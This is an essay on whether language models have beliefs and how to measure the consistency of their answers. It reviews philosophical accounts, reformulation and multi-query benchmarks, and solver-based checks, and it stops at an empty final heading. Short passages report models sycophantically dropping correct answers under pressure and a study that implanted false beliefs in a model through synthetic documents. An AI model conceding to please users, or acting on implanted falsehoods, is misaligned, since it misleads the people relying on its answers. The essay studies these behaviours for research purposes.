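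The philosophers Goldstein and Lederman (2025) apply the view to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* In the definition that Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that the hypothesis should also be reasonably simple. Goldstein and Lederman hypothesize that a chatbot wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue whatever goals its prompt specifies.

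Suppose the chatbot believes Mill Bridge has a weight limit and wants the driver to arrive safely. We would then expect it to send her around the bridge, warn her if she plans to cross it fully loaded, and mention the limit when she asks what could delay her. If these predictions keep coming true, and the opposite hypothesis predicts its behavior less well, an interpretationist will say that the chatbot has the belief.

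Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, adds that the prediction has to work by treating the system as at least somewhat rational. Astronomers can predict eclipses without crediting the moon with beliefs, so predictability alone is not enough. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism still implies that too many artificial systems have mental states. A thermostat, for example, behaves as though it believed the room was cold and wanted it warmer. An interpretationist can reply that a simpler description predicts the thermostat just as well. Nobody has a simpler description that predicts a chatbot's advice about bridges, but that may only be because we understand so little about how the chatbot works.

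The dispute is partly about where to look for a model's beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine internal representations as well as dispositions to act. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that methods for finding beliefs inside a model are too fragile, and want research to start from behavior. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, offers a way to postpone the question by saying that a system has a "quasi-belief" if one can interpret its behavior as belief, whether or not the belief is genuine. Most tests of consistency require only quasi-beliefs.

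Interpretationism changes what an inconsistency means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* distinguishes norms that regulate an activity from norms that partly constitute it. A motorist who runs a red light is still driving, but someone who moves the pieces however she likes is not playing chess. For Hofweber and colleagues, a model that gives inconsistent answers can still have beliefs, which then violate a norm that applies to them. For an interpretationist, consistency is closer to the rules of chess. The model can have beliefs despite a few lapses, but if its answers are erratic enough, no set of beliefs predicts them, and so it has no beliefs that could be irrational.

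The accounts can also disagree about a model that behaves predictably. Suppose a chatbot always tells drivers that Mill Bridge has a weight limit but always routes heavy trucks across it. Hofweber and colleagues' formula assigns the chatbot a high credence that the limit exists, because it assents when asked. An interpretationist also has to explain the routes, and might conclude that the chatbot believes the bridge is safe and gives the warning for some other reason. On Brandom's account, if the chatbot can assert anything, it has committed itself to the claim that there is a limit, and the routes conflict with that commitment whatever the chatbot believes.

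They also disagree about pre-trained models. If attributing beliefs to such a model predicted its behavior, an interpretationist would have to accept that the model has them, even though nobody had ever rated its answers for truth.

### How much consistency to ask for

All these accounts need some standard of consistency, and a perfect one would condemn everybody. Harman's point that logic is not a theory of reasoning leaves what Steinberger, in *Consequence and Normative Guidance*, calls a gap. Logic tells us that the rule and the date entail the weight limit, but not what anyone should believe as a result. To close the gap we would need what MacFarlane named a bridge principle, which leads from a fact about entailment to a norm for belief. Applied to the driver's case, some candidates are:

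- If you believe the rule and the date, you ought to believe the limit.
- You ought not to believe the rule and the date while disbelieving the limit.
- You have a reason not to believe the rule and the date without also believing the limit.

The first is too strict. Someone who believes the date because of a baseless rumor should give up that belief rather than accept the limit as well. The second allows her to do either, or to have no opinion about the limit. The third gives her a reason to form one, but other considerations can outweigh it, such as having more important things to think about. MacFarlane tentatively favored combining the second and the third.

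Even the second principle runs into the preface paradox, in which a careful writer believes each claim in her book but reasonably expects the book to contain a mistake. Suppose a model makes 100 claims about county bridges, has a credence of 99% in each, and treats them as independent. Its credence that all 100 are true should be 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. It ought to affirm each claim when asked about it, and also to say that the list probably contains an error. Those 101 answers cannot all be true. With only ten claims, its credence that all were true would be about 90%, so the paradox would not arise.

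Adding up the model's credences distinguishes this harmless inconsistency from a bad one. If *n* statements cannot all be true, at most *n* − 1 of them are true, so credences that obey the laws of probability add up to at most *n* − 1. For the 100 claims and the admission of error, the limit is 100. The model's credences add up to 99 + 0.63, or 99.63, which is within the limit. For the rule, the date and the denial that Mill Bridge has a weight limit, the limit is 2. A model with 99% credence in each of the three has a total of 2.97, and expecting to make some mistakes does not justify exceeding the limit.

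A test that marks every inconsistent set of answers as a failure would treat these two cases alike. Using small sets of statements, or recording how confident the model was in each statement, would be fairer and more informative. It also makes little sense to demand that a person or a model keep all of its beliefs consistent, because, as Hofweber and colleagues point out, checking a large body of statements for consistency is extremely hard computationally.

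### Which entity holds the belief

Two people who disagree with each other have not contradicted themselves, because self-contradiction requires one believer to hold both views. It is an open question whether two conversations with the same chatbot are more like two people or one, so conflicting answers across them may not be a self-contradiction.

The most obvious candidate for what holds the beliefs is the model, meaning the weights. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects it because the model is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across contexts for any one set of beliefs to fit. A particular piece of hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may run on servers in several cities and one server may handle many conversations at once. These problems suggest the instance, which is tied to one conversation and not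 to any machine.

Chalmers prefers the conversational thread, which survives even if the company switches to another model partway through. Beckmann and Butlin think such a switch replaces one mind with another. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them later. A different model cannot use these results, so it has to process the whole conversation again. Beckmann and Butlin cite an experiment in which Claude was given a line about a carrot ending in "grab it" and had to write a second line that rhymed. Before Claude began that line, its internal activity already represented the word "rabbit". If a different model took over after "His hunger", it might end the line with "habit" instead. So if a chatbot says 1931 before a switch and 1962 after it, Chalmers could say that it contradicted itself, while Beckmann and Butlin could say that two minds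 disagreed.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that no believer persists through the conversation. On his view, as Keeling and Street (2026) describe it, the character that seems to be talking is a projection in the user's mind, partly because several models may take part in producing it. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the stored results connect one step of a conversation to the next much more richly than the transcript alone does. This is a good reply to the claim that only the transcript connects the steps, but it doesn't show that what persists is a belief.

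The remaining candidate for the believer is the persona, a stable character with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that developers aim for in post-training. A persona could be a believer within one conversation, or a single believer across all the conversations in which it appears. Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on an open model, Qwen 3 32B. A long conversation had led the model to talk as if it were conscious, and when they asked it ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then edited the stored activity from its earlier replies, without changing the text, and it called itself a "language model" every time. The persona therefore depended partly on stored activity, not only on the transcript's words. They call the result preliminary, and it comes from one model much weaker than today's best.

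Not every role a model plays is a persona in this sense. Beckmann and Butlin cite research in which a model's internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact when it played historical figures. The assistant has not contradicted itself if the driver asks the chatbot to answer as an engineer from 1940 and the engineer has never heard of a bridge built in 1962.

The table applies the main candidates to three cases.

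| Holder of the belief | Two new conversations, given no evidence, say 1931 and 1928 | One conversation has the register and says 1962; another says 1931 | The persona changes during a conversation, and so does the date, without new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Self-contradiction | Self-contradiction, unless different evidence excuses it | Self-contradiction |
| The instance | Disagreement | Disagreement with different evidence | Unsupported change of mind |
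| The persona in one conversation | Disagreement | Disagreement with different evidence | Disagreement |
| The persona across conversations | Self-contradiction | Self-contradiction, unless different evidence excuses it | Disagreement |

Beckmann and Butlin discuss a version of the second case, in which two users give the same persona conflicting but credible news, and the persona then believes a statement in one conversation and its opposite in the other. They compare this to a person who believes different things at different times, because different experiences explain the two beliefs. The comparison seems right for the register, but it does not help with 1931 and 1928, since no experience explains the difference between those answers. The weights may be better described there as encoding one uncertain opinion, perhaps 50% for 1931 and 30% for 1928, with each conversation showing a sample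 from it. The mistake would then be stating either date without hedging.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much of an opinion belongs to the instance. They had a model reason about the same case five separate times, for example about whether a certain player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and drew several probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. With Gemma 12B, a small open model, and the larger DeepSeek 3.2, typically about half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. Instances with the same weights and the same question had reasoned their way to different opinions. But answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers that followed another, so at least for these two models, an opinion depends on both the weights and the instance.

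Which norms apply also depends on whether the believer is the weights or the instance. Hofweber and colleagues hold that norms for changing beliefs in response to evidence do not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. This is plausible for the weights, which do not change when the driver looks up a register. But they accept that people get evidence from what others tell them, and the instance receives the driver's report of the register in much the same way. If the instance holds the belief, it can be at fault for ignoring what she tells it, and also for abandoning a date when she has given it no evidence.

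## What rival explanations predict and how to test between them

Suppose the chatbot has said that Mill Bridge was built in 1931, and it says yes when the driver asks whether the bridge was already there in 1955. The two answers agree, but could do so for quite different reasons.

The model's answers may be coherent only on the surface. In text about an old bridge, "yes" usually follows a question like hers, so the model may have answered "yes" without using the date.

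The chatbot may instead have inferred the answer from the context. In that case, it found "1931" earlier in the conversation and correctly worked out that the bridge stood there in 1955. The reasoning is sound, but only the text persists, so if someone deleted the line with the date, the chatbot would have nothing to reason from.

Or the model may have a stable commitment to the date. That commitment would then produce both answers, and it should also show in other conversations, in how the chatbot responds to the register and in the routes it recommends.

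| Test | Surface coherence only | Inference from the context | Stable commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | The answer may change with the phrasing | Same answer while the premises are in the conversation | Same answer with or without the premises in the conversation |
| Ask in a fresh conversation | Answers vary, unless the training text strongly favors one | Same answer only if the user supplies the premises again | Same answer, or the same mix of answers if the model is unsure |
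| Withdraw a premise | The model may announce a change, but later answers don't reliably follow it | The conclusion goes when the premise goes, and returns with it | The conclusion goes, unless the model has other grounds for it that nobody has mentioned |
| Object without evidence | The model gives way if concessions usually follow objections | It keeps the answer, because the premises haven't changed | It keeps the answer even when the premises are out of view |
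| Ask for a decision later | The decision may ignore the answer | The decision fits the answer while the answer is in view | The decision fits the answer even in a separate conversation |

The last two columns differ mainly when the premises are missing from the conversation, so the most informative tests remove the premises. Starting a fresh conversation does this, but it can reveal only a commitment that belongs to the weights. A commitment that belongs to one instance would have to persist within a conversation without appearing in its text.

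Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, used a guessing game to test whether a model sticks to a secret choice. They gave a model ten numbers, told it to pick one secretly, and had another model ask yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn they copied the conversation and asked, in the copy, which number the model had picked. GPT-4o's visible answers never contradicted each other, but the number it named changed on 43% of turns. Random sampling doesn't explain the changes, because the software always chose the most likely token. GPT-4o probably never picked a number, and produced one only when asked. When the chosen number was put into the context, the answer stopped changing, as we would expect if the model infers its answer from the context. But the models are old, and a secret number is a special case because the weights contain nothing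 about it. A model could still give stable answers about a date it learned in training.

Stable answers alone don't establish a commitment either, since a phone book also gives the same number every time. So the table also includes withdrawn premises, objections and decisions.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) applied such tests to a model whose source of information was already known. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, was given false claims, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F. One version got the claim from its instructions, and another learned it from training on 40,000 invented documents. Both versions used the claim in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. When a second model argued against the claim, the version with instructions often gave it up, while the trained version mostly kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge. A test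 of decisions alone would therefore have missed the difference. The trained version also kept a false claim despite good arguments against it, which a speaker who revises for reasons should not have done.

The opposite problem affects a test in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), which trained the same model to speak as people from the past. The model took on these identities in 98% of its answers about who it was, but defended their outdated beliefs only 14% of the time when told "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." This suggests that the role was shallow, but giving way was also the correct response, because the beliefs were false and experts do disagree with them. An objection tests commitment fairly only if the original answer was right and the objection adds no evidence.

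### Other causes of the same results

A model may have seen the test questions in training. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) also describes a milder problem, in which the model has seen many questions of the same type. After three school math problems, a fourth may still require reasoning, but after 10,000 the next may require only habit. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) checks for memorization by editing the questions. If an edit changes the meaning, a model that reasons should change its answer, while a model that recites will tend to repeat the old answer. If an edit changes only the wording, the answer should stay the same.

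The scoring method can make a model appear sensitive to wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions in 12 formats. With a rigid scoring method, the accuracy of the small model Gemma 2 on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the format, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a judge model scored the answers by their meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point. Some sensitivity was real, though. Human annotators checked 300 questions and found that for 27% of them, the format affected whether the answer was correct.

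Judge models also make errors. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models compared pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same pair, and the two judges agreed on only 76% of the tasks. The answers in each pair were close in quality, which makes disagreement more likely. Their order also varied between runs, so part of the 13.6% may come from the judges favoring whichever answer came first.

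Errors like these can make a consistent model look inconsistent. Suppose a model contradicts itself on 5% of question pairs, and the judge misclassifies 10% of both the contradictory and the consistent pairs. The judge will label 14% of all pairs contradictory (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), nearly three times the true rate. Choosing a judge with more stable verdicts doesn't necessarily help. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how stable a judge's verdicts are under rewording, so a judge that is wrong in the same way every time gets a perfect score.

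Training to agree complicates any test that uses objections. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites studies in which some kinds of agreement with the user grew stronger after training on human preferences, although most of this evidence is observational. A model that gives way to "are you sure?" may therefore have no commitment to its answer, or it may have one that this training hides. In *The Epistemic Cost of Preference Optimization*, Atri proposes varying pressure and evidence separately. The driver could ask calmly or insist, in each case with or without the register. If the chatbot gives way when she insists without the register, she can ask for a route in a new conversation to see whether the concession was only politeness.

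A model can also stand firm for a poor reason. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models tended to stick to an earlier answer when they could see it and it was presented as their own, but not when it was attributed to another model. Some of the firmness that a test would count as commitment can therefore come from a label in the context.

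Consistency scores also tend to rise with knowledge, even if the model never relates one answer to another, because correct answers are consistent with each other. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so the score depends only on whether the model keeps its choice as the conversation continues. On this measure, size alone did not make models more consistent. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* suggests another method, which is to ask about facts that nobody knows. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not be confident both that it is even and that it is odd.

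### Chance in the answers and in the items

Suppose a model says yes 90% of the time when someone asks whether Mill Bridge has a weight limit, and yes 10% of the time when someone asks whether it has none. These probabilities are coherent, since they add up to 100%. But if a tester asks each question once, in separate conversations, the model will say yes to both 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1) and no to both another 9% (0.1 × 0.9). The two answers will therefore contradict each other 18% of the time.

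Now suppose the model answers yes to the second question 20% of the time. Its probabilities add up to 110%, which is a real fault, but its single answers contradict each other 26% of the time, not much more than before. Counting contradictions between single answers is therefore a poor way to find the fault. A better way is to ask each question many times and add the two frequencies of yes. Having the model always choose the most likely answer removes the contradictions in both cases, but it also hides the fault and makes an answer with a probability of 51% look as firm as one with a probability of 99%.

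The number of test items matters too. If a model passes a proportion *p* of *n* independent items, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For a model that keeps its answer on 15 of 30 items, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points, and the margin is about 18 points, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. If another model keeps its answer on 21 of 30 similar items, it scores 20 points higher, but the margin on that difference is about 24 points, so the result doesn't establish which model is steadier. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

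Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that this formula usually understates the uncertainty in small tests. For a perfect score, it wrongly gives a margin of zero. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is 89% to 100% for a score of 30 out of 30. Asking the same 30 questions ten times each measures more precisely how a model answers those questions, but it is less informative than asking 300 different questions.

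### A fair comparison with people

People are less consistent than one might expect, which makes them a less demanding standard for language models. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements on a paper survey. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements. Participants read these aloud and explained their ratings, and 69% missed at least one reversal. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers on issues such as taxes and nuclear power during a Swedish election campaign. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain.

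The rate at which people correct altered answers varies between experiments. They corrected 12% and 41% in two experiments in *Depolarizing American voters*, and 61% in *Self-delivered misinformation*. Missing an alteration also doesn't show that someone had no opinion. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that people in Argentina were less confident in altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change.

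Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people and models notice when they are misinformed about their own choices. Fifty people chose the better of two AI responses, and on some trials the next page presented the other response as their choice. They missed 91% of these swaps. Wu also calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had rejected, and nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time. But the models still had their original choice and their reasons for it in the context, while the people had to rely on memory. When Wu had the models choose without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false report 52% of the time instead of 1.5%, though six models still rejected it nearly every time.

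A fairer comparison would let people look back at their earlier answers, as a model can within a conversation. A fresh instance of the model has no record of earlier answers, so it cannot notice a reversal. The closest human comparison is someone who retakes a survey after forgetting their first answers.

People also depart from the logic-textbook standard when they revise their beliefs. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave people a rule, a fact and new information that conflicted with them. For example, worry makes it difficult to concentrate, a person is worried, and yet that person concentrates well. In 83% of the explanations that the researchers could classify, people changed the rule, often by adding an exception, rather than doubting the fact. In another of their studies, 67% of the revisions changed more statements than consistency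 required. So if the driver finds a county notice that Mill Bridge has no limit, and the chatbot concludes that the rule about old bridges has exceptions, it has revised its view as people usually do. The studies don't show how readily people accept a correction, because the researchers designed them so that participants would accept the new information.

Comparing a model with ordinary people is a reasonable way to judge whether it is consistent enough to have beliefs, since almost everyone agrees that people have them. But a driver who asks a chatbot about a bridge would do better to compare it with a county engineer, who would look up the bridge before answering.

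## Testing whether answers agree across related questions

Language models can now sustain very long arguments. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 mathematics problems. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems computers can solve approximately. For this result and many others, OpenAI supplied a proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the results by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, marks those with a Lean proof and quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

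According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent papers used. Comparing those two papers would probably not have exposed the mistake, because both relied on the same construction.

Models also do very well on older logic tests. In *BIS Reasoning 1.0*, Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues (2026) tested models on Japanese syllogisms whose conclusions follow from the premises but are hard to believe. GPT-5-mini got up to 99.7% right, while the older GPT-4o got about 80%. *LogiConBench*, a newer set of logic problems, was created partly because GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast already scored above 95% on earlier consistency tests.

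A model that can write a sound proof may still give inconsistent answers to separate questions. It could prove a theorem in one conversation and deny an easy consequence of it in the next. While writing a proof, the model has every earlier line in its context, but two conversations about Mill Bridge don't share a context. A mathematician can also discard failed attempts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the published results cover roughly 9%. The driver, however, gets one answer and has to rely on it.

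### Rewording one question

A reformulation test starts with a question whose correct answer is known. The tester rewrites it by a rule that also fixes the correct answer to the new version, then asks each version separately. For Mill Bridge, the versions could be:

| Form | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | If a bridge dates from before 1950, it has a weight limit. Mill Bridge dates from before 1950. Does it have a weight limit? | Yes |
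| Contrapositive | If a bridge has no weight limit, it does not date from before 1950. Mill Bridge dates from before 1950. Does it have a weight limit? | Yes |
| Double negation | Same premises as the base. Is it not the case that Mill Bridge has no weight limit? | Yes |
| Negation flip | Same premises as the base. Does Mill Bridge have no weight limit? | No |
| Passive voice | Same premises as the base. Is the weight of vehicles on Mill Bridge limited? | Yes |

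The contrapositive swaps the two halves of a conditional and negates both, which gives a logically equivalent sentence. The passive version is a control because it changes the wording but not the logic.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 families of five questions in this way. A family counts as consistent only if the model gets all five answers right. Consistency therefore cannot exceed base accuracy, and some gap is inevitable because the model can miss any of the five questions. If a model answered every form as accurately as the base question, and its errors were independent, its consistency would be its base accuracy to the fifth power. For GPT-5.4-mini that is 0.989⁵, or 94.6%. The third column gives this figure for each model.

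| Model | Base accuracy | Expected consistency | Measured consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 94.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 94.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 69.2% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 77.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 85.4% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 93.2% | 96.9% |

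Only the two OpenAI models with reasoning switched off did worse than expected. The others did better, probably because their errors clustered in the same families. So the lower consistency than accuracy in all seven rows, which Gu and Chen emphasize, is not very informative by itself. GPT-5.4-mini's shortfall of 34 points is more informative. It got the base question right in about 346 families but all five questions right in only 211, so in about 135 families it answered the base question correctly but gave at least one other answer that didn't fit. Sampling doesn't explain this, because the researchers had the software choose the most likely token.

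The errors depended on the kind of rewriting. GPT-5.4-mini failed on the contrapositive in about 80 of 290 families and on double negation in 54 of 350, but on the passive voice in only 4 of 300. Gu and Chen describe these scores as the share of families in which both the base answer and the reworded answer were correct. That can't be quite right, since o4-mini's score of 99.1% on negation flips exceeds its base accuracy of 98.6%. The scores fit better as the share of families in which the two answers agreed. Under either definition, GPT-5.4-mini made more errors when the rewriting changed the negations than when it changed only the wording. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Immediate Inference*, likewise found that models handled negation and quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some") inconsistently even in single-step inferences.

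Some of this difficulty may come from ambiguity in English. "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" has the answer "yes" on a strict reading, but a person could take it as a request to confirm that the ground is dry, and say no. Gu and Chen think that models have much more trouble with stacked negations than people do, but they didn't test people on their questions. Some of their labels are also imprecise. One question labeled a "contrapositive" asks whether a claim that cats are not mammals would be incorrect, which isn't a contrapositive. Ambiguity is a less likely explanation for errors on the ordinary contrapositives, which are clearly worded, and GPT-5.4-mini did worst on contrapositives.

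Reasoning before the answer raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency from 60.3% to 85.4%. Prompting it to think step by step, with the built-in reasoning off, added only 1.4 points, within the margin of error. With GPT-5.4, reasoning raised consistency on nested negations from 50% to 94% but lowered it on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%, so the overall score stayed the same. GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of those 250 "all" and "some" questions, and all 119 answers were wrong according to the answer key.

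Some of the apparent errors might come from the answer key. Traditional logic allows one to infer "some unicorns are white" from "all unicorns are white", but modern logic doesn't, because there may be no unicorns. *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) found that Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models mostly reason in the traditional way, while the Qwen models shift to the modern one. If GPT-5.4 adopted the modern reading when it reasoned and the key used the traditional one, an answer that is correct in modern logic would be marked wrong.

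But that would not explain why GPT-5.4 answered equivalent questions differently. It answered "cannot be determined" to 24 of the 50 base questions and 38 of the 50 double negations. It gave that answer 119 times across the five question forms, but only five times on one of them. So at most five of the 40 failed families can have received "cannot be determined" on every form, and in at least 35 the answers disagreed.

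These tests date from April 2026, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. Without the questions about quantities, GPT-5.4 with reasoning already reached 97.7%. For models that reason before they answer, contradictions between simple rewordings seem to be a shrinking problem, with a few persistent exceptions. But a cheap model that answers immediately, the kind many products use, can still get nearly every base question right while contradicting itself in more than a third of the families.

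### Several answers at once

Suppose the driver gives the chatbot a county notice saying a storm has closed at least one of Mill Bridge, Ford Bridge and Weir Bridge. She asks about each in turn, and the chatbot says each is open. Any two of these answers are consistent with the notice, but all three together are not, so checking the answers in pairs would miss the conflict.

Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, offer measures for such sets. They give a model a case file of premises and about five related statements, and the model labels each statement as entailed by the premises, contradicted by them, or unknown. Software translates the premises *P* and the commitment *c* behind each answer into logical formulas. After *t* answers, the model's position is

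*B*ₜ = *P* ∧ *c*₁ ∧ … ∧ *c*ₜ

where ∧ means "and". The set is consistent if some possible situation makes the whole formula true.

The main measure is the share of sets that are still consistent after the last answer, which the driver's set is not. A second measure gives credit for how long a set stays consistent, which for the driver's set is two answers out of three. The third, revision cost, is the smallest number of answers that would have to change to restore consistency, in this case one.

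Answers can have a low revision cost even when all of them are wrong. The notice doesn't specify which bridge is closed, so the correct label for all three is "unknown", and the chatbot got every one wrong. A model that answered "unknown" to everything would also never be inconsistent, because that answer adds no commitment. These measures therefore make sense only alongside accuracy.

Salla and colleagues built 390 case files on matters such as scheduling and access control, and tested open models, none of them among today's strongest. DeepSeek-R1 answered 80% of the questions correctly when asked one at a time, and 56% of its sets of five answers were consistent. If its errors had been independent, only about a third of the sets (0.8⁵) would have been entirely correct, so many of its wrong answers must have been consistent with its other answers. For the other four models in the main comparison,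 46% to 55% of sets were consistent.

*Time as Structure* (2026), a small study of legal documents, asked questions whose answers are linked by arithmetic. They included when someone presented a claim, when the deadline was, how many days late the claim was and whether it was in time. The number of days late must equal the presentation date minus the deadline, and the claim is in time only if that number is zero or less. A tester can check whether the answers agree without knowing the facts of the case. When GPT-5.4 answered six such questions separately, its answers contradicted each other in four of seven cases.

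Putting all six questions into one request removed the contradictions, but agreement with the tribunal's verdicts fell from five cases to four for GPT-5.4, and from four of six to two of seven for a small Gemma model. With so few cases, the drop for GPT-5.4 could easily be chance. Still, we would expect this result if the model works from its context, because once it has written the first date, it can make its later answers fit that date, whether or not the date is right.

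### Recognizing an inconsistent set

*LogiConBench* mostly tests whether a model can judge if a set of statements is consistent, which is a different ability from giving consistent answers. Its software generates two to five statements, joined by words such as "and", "or" and "if", and works out which combinations of true and false are possible. For example, if the statements are "Mill Bridge is open" and "Mill Bridge and Ford Bridge are both open", the only impossible combination of the four is that the first is false and the second is true.

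In the easier task, a model sees one combination and decides whether it leads to a contradiction. The best models were right in roughly 85% to 95% of cases. In the harder task, the model has to list every possible combination. GPT-5 did best, producing a perfect list 34% of the time on average when given three worked examples. With five statements, which allow 32 combinations, this fell to about 16%. Its lists were usually partly right.

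The 34% figure has attracted more attention than it deserves as a measure of consistency, because forgetting one row of a long table is not a contradiction. The task tests patience and bookkeeping as well as logic, and a modern system that can write and run a short program could compute the list.

The easier task also has a problem, because at least some of the errors models made without examples probably came from misunderstanding the task or the answer format. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 33% on sets of two statements, below the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 59% to 85% after seeing three examples, which are too few to teach a model logic.

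A third task comes closer to testing whether answers are consistent. Models were given up to five groups of facts and had to write a statement that fitted each group, passing if all the statements were true. Grok 4 Fast passed 84% of the time with two groups and 43% with five. Much of this drop comes from having more statements to get right, since a model that got each one right 91% of the time would pass 83% of the time with two groups and 62% with five. The groups also had no facts in common, so a statement about one group couldn't contradict a statement about another, and the score measures whether every statement was correct.

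### Consistency when every answer is right

More knowledgeable models have an advantage in all these tests. Tsujimura and colleagues remove it with multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. For example, a question might ask for a bridge that is open today and list four bridges, all of them open.

Greater size alone didn't make models more likely to stand by their choice, but further training on code and mathematics did. This seems plausible, since a program that assigns a value to a variable has to keep using that value. However, the same training made logical failures more common. Tsujimura and colleagues take this to mean that consistent belief and superficial consistency need not go together.

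This result is possible because a model can stick to its choice of Ford Bridge throughout a conversation and still draw a wrong conclusion from it, such as that no other bridge is open. If a tester reported only a single consistency score, the gain and the loss would at least partly cancel out, and the tester might conclude that the training had done little.

### Checking the answers with a solver

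One remedy is to have other software look for the contradictions. The system of Salla and colleagues works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and translates its answer into a logical formula.
2. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true, adds the formula to those from earlier answers.
3. If the set has become inconsistent, the solver picks out a group of answers that conflict.
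4. The model sees the conflict and proposes a change, which the system accepts if it restores consistency. After two failed attempts, the system replaces the latest answer with "unknown".

In a simpler version, the system skips the model's proposal and falls back on "unknown" straight away. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1:

| Method | Accuracy | Consistent sets | Revision cost | Time taken |
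|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 80% | 56% | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| Written reasoning first | 84% | 60% | 1.7 | 1.16 |
| Majority vote of 20 answers | 86% | 63% | 1.6 | 2.75 |
| Solver check | 82% | 88% | 0.6 | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 0.3 | 1.55 |

Voting gave the most accurate answers, but more than a third of the sets were still inconsistent because each question was voted on separately. The solver improved consistency much more than voting did, though it improved accuracy slightly less.

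The 94% does not measure how many sets are correct. When an answer causes a conflict, the system first tries to keep the earlier answers. In the storm example, it would keep "Mill Bridge is open" and "Ford Bridge is open" and change the answer about Weir Bridge, perhaps to "closed". The set would then be consistent, but every answer in it would still be unsupported. If the last question had been about a different bridge, the system would have changed that answer instead.

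Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. In a second comparison, the solver check raised DeepSeek-R1's share of consistent sets from 62% to 92%, while "unknown" answers rose only from 18% to 19%. Each set has about five answers, so if the check works by changing conflicting answers to "unknown", fixing 30% of the sets should have added at least about six points. Salla and colleagues present the stable figure as evidence that the system doesn't improve its results by declining to answer. That may be right, but then it is unclear how the simpler version repaired so many sets. DeepSeek-R1's starting accuracy also differs between the two comparisons, at 80% in one and 68% in the other.

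The translation into formulas is another weak point, because the model does it. Human reviewers judged about 93% of the translations accurate. A solver can also check only what can be put into formulas. It would easily handle the dates and weight limits of county bridges, but it could do little with Claude's claim that AI companions give "genuine comfort", because the hard part there was deciding what the claim ruled out.

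### Training for agreement

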